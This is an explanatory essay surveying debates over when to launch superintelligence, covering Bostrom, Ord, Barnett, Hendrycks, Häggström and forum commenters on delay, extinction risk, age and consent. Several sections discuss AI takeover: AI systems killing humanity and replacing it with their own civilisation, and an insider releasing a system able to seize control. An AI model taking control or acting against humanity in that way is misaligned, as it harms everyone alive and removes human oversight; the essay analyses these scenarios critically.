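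Toby Ord doubts that bringing progress forward is clearly good for humanity in the long run. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he finds that whether humanity would benefit from all progress coming a year sooner depends on how human history ends.

Suppose that a year of life today is worth 1 and a year in humanity's final era is worth 100. If history ends on a fixed date, perhaps because the stars burn out, speeding up progress by a year replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 100, a gain of 99. But progress may also bring the end closer, for instance if humanity is bound to invent something that destroys it. The end then comes a year sooner too, so humanity loses a year worth 1 and gains nothing in return. Ord thinks people know too little about the link between progress and extinction to say which case is closer to the truth, so he would rather change which kinds of progress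 come first than speed everything up.

Bostrom's essay implicitly uses the fixed date, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone is there to use it. Any calculation for people now alive also uses the fixed date, because ageing will kill a 70-year-old at about the same time whenever AI arrives, unless it arrives soon enough to prevent that. The value of earlier arrival is therefore much more certain for living individuals than for humanity as a whole.

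### If an AI civilisation replaced humanity

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning applies much better to an asteroid than to AI. (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.) An asteroid could leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build a civilisation of their own and perhaps spread through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but most of civilisation's long future would still happen.

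The delay worth accepting to reduce the risk depends on how good the AI civilisation would be. Let a be its value as a fraction of the value of a future under human control. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about 10 million × (1 − a) years. If the AI civilisation were 99% as good, the reduction would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years. The far future has a negligible effect on the calculation only if a is almost exactly 1.

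David Denkenberger made this point in the comments under Barnett's post. He argued that so much is at stake that even a tiny difference in quality between the two futures would outweigh eight billion deaths, and he thought it extremely unlikely that they would be equally good. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now might only delay the loss of human control by a period that is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger also thinks humans will probably lose control eventually, but he answered that even a one in a billion chance of keeping it would still make the stakes astronomical.

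His arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show which future would be better. Someone with no idea whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one should treat the expected difference as zero, however large the actual difference may be. In that case, Barnett's conclusion still holds. Arguing for delay requires some reason to expect that the AI civilisation would be worse.

One possible reason is that AI systems might not be conscious, so nobody would enjoy what they built. Barnett sees no justification for thinking that only biological brains can produce moral value. Dylan Richardson, another commenter, thought even a conscious AI might have a mind very unlike a human one. It might have only brief experiences that begin and end with each task, or feel mostly pain. He put the chance of such fragmentary minds at 50%, which he called a random guess.

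Another reason is that AI might care about the wrong things. In an earlier post, Barnett compared replacement by AI to each human generation dying and giving way to the next, and argued that people who mind the first so much more than the second are favouring the human species for its own sake. A reader objected that parents and children share genes and a culture, and therefore most of their values. Barnett answered that human data and training methods will shape AI systems too. That is a fair reason to expect some resemblance, but if AI had just killed everybody, as in the case at issue, that would be strong evidence that the training had failed to pass on the values people care about most.

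Some catastrophes would leave no AI successor. Toby Tremlett pointed out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could look after themselves. If everyone died, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop. Suppose such catastrophes make up a twentieth of the risk, and that a delay reduces every part of the risk in proportion. Cutting the total risk by one percentage point would then still be worth a delay of 500,000 years, even if the other catastrophes left an AI civilisation exactly as good as a human one.

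### Whether anyone can predict the far future

Barnett's other objection would apply even if an AI takeover left the universe empty of value. He argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, when experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over 20 years. He adds that no one would accept a catastrophic war today because of a calculation about benefits in the distant future. He therefore thinks people should judge AI by its effects on those alive now, as they judge almost everything else.

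Charlie Guthmann replied that some questions about the far future are easier to answer than others. Someone who watched the first humans appear could not have predicted much about the lives of chimpanzees today, but might have guessed that humans would dominate them and that chimpanzee numbers would fall. Extinction is unusually predictable in one respect, because it can't be reversed. The effects of a housing law, by contrast, fade as later governments change it.

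Guthmann also thought Barnett applied his doubts unevenly. If the harms of AI are too uncertain to count, its medical benefits shouldn't be treated as guaranteed. New drugs can take decades to reach patients, and Guthmann put the minimum time for approval alone at about seven years. If AI capable of inventing them arrived in 2030, he would expect a significant effect in the early 2040s. That delay also leaves more time for something to go wrong before the cures arrive.

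Barnett would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He says nearly a billion people would die in those ten years. At the current rate of about 62 million deaths a year, the number is nearer 620 million. His conclusion still holds if only people now alive count, because one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to only 82 million deaths. The delay he refuses would reduce the risk by 0.1 points for each year of waiting, the same rate at which Greenblatt, who gives great weight to future people, would be roughly indifferent.

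In practice, Barnett expects a delay to remove very little risk. He thinks AI is improving in the same way that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer, which was through people using them widely, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. A commenter called titotal agreed that society learns as technology spreads, but pointed out that learning is harder when change is very fast, so it is an odd reason to speed up. The analogy also assumes that people survive the mistakes. Engineers could study a crashed aeroplane and build a better one, but nobody could learn from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

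### Accepting extinction for the sake of AI

Barnett regards human extinction as a terrible outcome, but some people go further than he does and would accept it if AI made good use of the universe. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, attacks this view in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) and warns that it has influence inside AI companies.

Hendrycks describes two arguments for accepting AI as humanity's successor. Accelerationists regard more intelligent beings as humanity's natural heirs. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, for example, has said that people should not resist succession to AI. Utilitarians may accept succession out of concern for well-being, because a universe full of happy AI systems could contain far more of it than one reserved for humans. Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous because their reasoning sounds compassionate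 and they can defend it openly at work.

Hendrycks offers little evidence of how many people hold this view. He cites estimates by one researcher, Andrew Critch at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally better, and about 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also points to the many people in senior positions at AI companies who come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has close ties to utilitarian thought. But that movement has also produced much of the work on preventing human extinction, and Hendrycks allows that possibly none of the people he has in mind endorse extinction.

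Hendrycks worries that if voters decided to limit the power of AI permanently, a utilitarian who thought this would forfeit an enormous amount of AI well-being might release a system capable of taking control, accepting some risk to humans. He calls this an insider threat and thinks the US government should eventually block such influence. He objects partly on democratic grounds, because a small group would be risking everyone's lives on the basis of a moral theory that most people reject.

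Even for a utilitarian, though, welcoming AI successors is a poor reason to hurry. An AI with badly chosen goals would have no particular reason to create happy minds. If the aim is a flourishing AI civilisation, raising the chance of getting one by a percentage point is still worth a delay of ten million years. Only someone who thinks any sufficiently intelligent successor would be good, whatever it wanted or felt, has nothing to gain from taking more care.

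Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, in which people care about others in proportion to how close their connection is. A parent may put a child far ahead of a stranger without ignoring the stranger. Critics say this principle might excuse nationalism or worse. Applied to the timing of AI, Eigenism would give most weight to living people and their near descendants, so it would support a delay somewhere between the two extremes.

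### Conflicts between old and young

The interests of people alive now also differ. The table shows how much a one-year delay for safety work would have to lower the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile for people of each age, if they cared only about their own lifespan. It assumes a 20% risk of catastrophe and uses rough death rates for a rich country.

| Age | Chance of dying this year | Reduction needed (percentage points) |
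|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | None |
| 40 | 0.2% | 0.09 |
| 60 | 1% | 0.7 |
| 80 | 5% | 4 |
| 90 | 15% | 14 |

If a year of work cut the risk by one percentage point, people under about 65 would gain by waiting and most older people would lose. The average reduction needed across the whole population is 0.53 points, but few people's own break-even point is close to that. Half the people in the world are younger than about 31, and they would need a reduction of less than 0.1 points. If people voted selfishly, a majority would support many delays that shorten the average life, because most of the loss would fall on an elderly minority.

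People who are poor, ill or old have reason to prefer an earlier launch. Bostrom argues that this should affect policy on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off and would therefore make the best launch date earlier. The sick and the old have a further claim because they can't wait for better odds.

Suppose a group of ten people includes one old person with a 5% chance of dying this year and nine others with a 0.2% chance each. If all ten count equally, a year's delay has to remove about 0.5 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. If the old person's interests count double, it has to remove 0.8 points, and if they count half, 0.3 points is enough.

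Whether an old person should count for more than a young one depends on how we judge who is worse off. The old are worse off if we look at the years people have left, but the young are worse off if we look at the years they have already had. Bostrom finds the second standard implausible. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to the drug merely for having lived less so far.

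He thinks total length of life is a better standard. In rich countries, people aged about 80 may be the worst off by this measure, because children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived most people. This again favours an earlier launch. He leaves the answer open for poor countries because of their high infant mortality.

The main opposing argument is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a life of about 70 years is complete and further years add little. Accepting it would considerably lengthen the best delay before launch, because long lives would be a smaller part of AI's benefits and the young, who have not yet had their 70 years, would have the most to lose from a failed launch. Greenblatt guesses that most people hold something close to this view, caring much more about saving children and younger adults than about letting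 others reach 130.

Bostrom replies that extra years in old age look unattractive because they now bring illness and loneliness, which successful AI might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives even in poor conditions, but weaker evidence about how society should rank their claims against those of a child, because a person can want something badly without having the strongest claim to it.

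### Consent and what people actually want

The main objection to Bostrom's 2026 paper is that it measures the wrong thing. Its models assume that people are concerned with their own well-being, but Häggström writes that most people's preferences are very different. If most people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than answer 20% or even 1%. Many also care about future generations, as he does, but Bostrom's section on caring for others covers only people already alive.

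This criticism applies even on a person-affecting view. If a living person wants humanity to survive, its extinction defeats something that person wanted. Suppose that, on average, people value humanity's survival k times as much as the lives of everyone now alive. The break-even rate then falls by a factor of 1 + k. With a 20% catastrophe risk, the range of views looks like this:

| What counts | Break-even rate (points a year) | Delay worth one percentage point |
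|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 3% discounting, life twice as good after AI | 1.5 | 8 months |
| People now alive, every year equal | 0.53 | Nearly 2 years |
| The same, plus humanity's survival (k = 1) | 0.26 | Nearly 4 years |
| The same, with k = 4 | 0.11 | About 9 years |
| All future lives over a billion years | 0.00000008 | 12 million years |

The best launch date also changes in the middle rows. If safety work cuts a 20% risk by a tenth each year and death rates rise as people age, the best wait for people who care only about their own lives is 8.4 years. It rises to about 13 years when k is 1 and about 20 when k is 4.

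Nobody knows what k is for most people. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic argued that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life. Governments also plan for nuclear waste over centuries. Bostrom replied that they spend far more on their present citizens and often leave debts to later ones. Barnett has pointed to a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked without prompting. But the same researchers found that many more people considered it uniquely bad when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. This suggests that k is above zero but depends heavily on how the question is asked.

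Häggström's deeper objection is that nobody should take such a risk with other people's lives without their informed consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even he thinks goes a little too far, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He considers it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. He says it would be paternalistic to give people a 95% chance of death and a small chance of a vastly longer life on the grounds that they are confused about what they want.

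In reply to a similar complaint on LessWrong, Bostrom said that although a patient makes the final decision about an operation, someone can still work out the risks to help them choose. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the analogy with surgery still doesn't fit, because people who object to superintelligence, unlike patients who refuse an operation, would be exposed to the danger anyway.

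A majority vote would not fully solve the problem either. The people who would die during a delay have not consented to it, and those who would live through it would probably outvote them. Children and future people could not vote at all. Consent is still a strong reason against secret or unilateral launches, since a developer who acts alone has not asked anyone, young or old.

### Killing 97% of people for certain

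In Bostrom's simplest comparison, launching AI raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below about 97%. He adds in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that would die. A LessWrong commenter took this literally and imagined someone who could give 3% of people another 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97% today. Almost everyone would find that offer monstrous, even though it would raise the average from 40 years to 42, exactly as the gamble does.

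The commenter then argued that the gamble is even worse, because survivors can have children and rebuild if 97% of people die, but there will probably be nobody left if everyone faces a 97% chance of dying together. So anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the offer that nearly everyone rejects. The same difficulty arises at lower risks. With a 50% starting risk and safety progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32%, which corresponds to killing almost a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

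Bostrom replied that 97% is only the level of risk at which a launch stops raising average life expectancy, not a level he meant to call acceptable, and that his later models add other considerations. He also thought there might be a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers were the same. Certain death for some would also make people's lives extremely unequal, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

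These replies explain why someone might reject the killing and still consider the gamble. A person may reasonably accept a dangerous operation for themselves while refusing to let a doctor kill one patient to save another. But part of that difference comes from the patient's consent, which is missing when a company launches superintelligence. Bostrom's replies also don't refute the point about future generations. The thought experiment shows that average life expectancy can't determine what is acceptable, and it most weakens the case for the very high risk limits that come from comparing AI with no AI at all.

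### One perspective among several

Bostrom's general defence is that he examined one moral perspective and did not recommend a policy. He had also planned to analyse the impersonal view, but left it for future work that "might never get done". In the discussion he said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies before combining them.

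Häggström calls this a deniability clause. He accuses Bostrom of preparing to argue boldly for rushing ahead and then, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that he was only doing calculations. He also thinks a philosopher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if the second half may come too late. Another critic noted that Bostrom often omits the "if", as when he states that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence without adding that this is so only from a particular point of view.

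Philosophers often study one principle at a time, and Bostrom's subtitle and opening pages make clear that he is considering only the interests of existing people. Häggström finds the subject very uncharacteristic of him, but Bostrom had already written in "Astronomical Waste" that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, and would have to balance deaths from old age against the danger of extinction. The 2026 paper supplies numbers for that balance. The critics have a stronger case against its practical advice to move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before launch. Bostrom offers this as a possible upshot just after saying that his analysis supports no particular policy, and a reader who gives future generations even moderate weight would need a separate argument for moving quickly.
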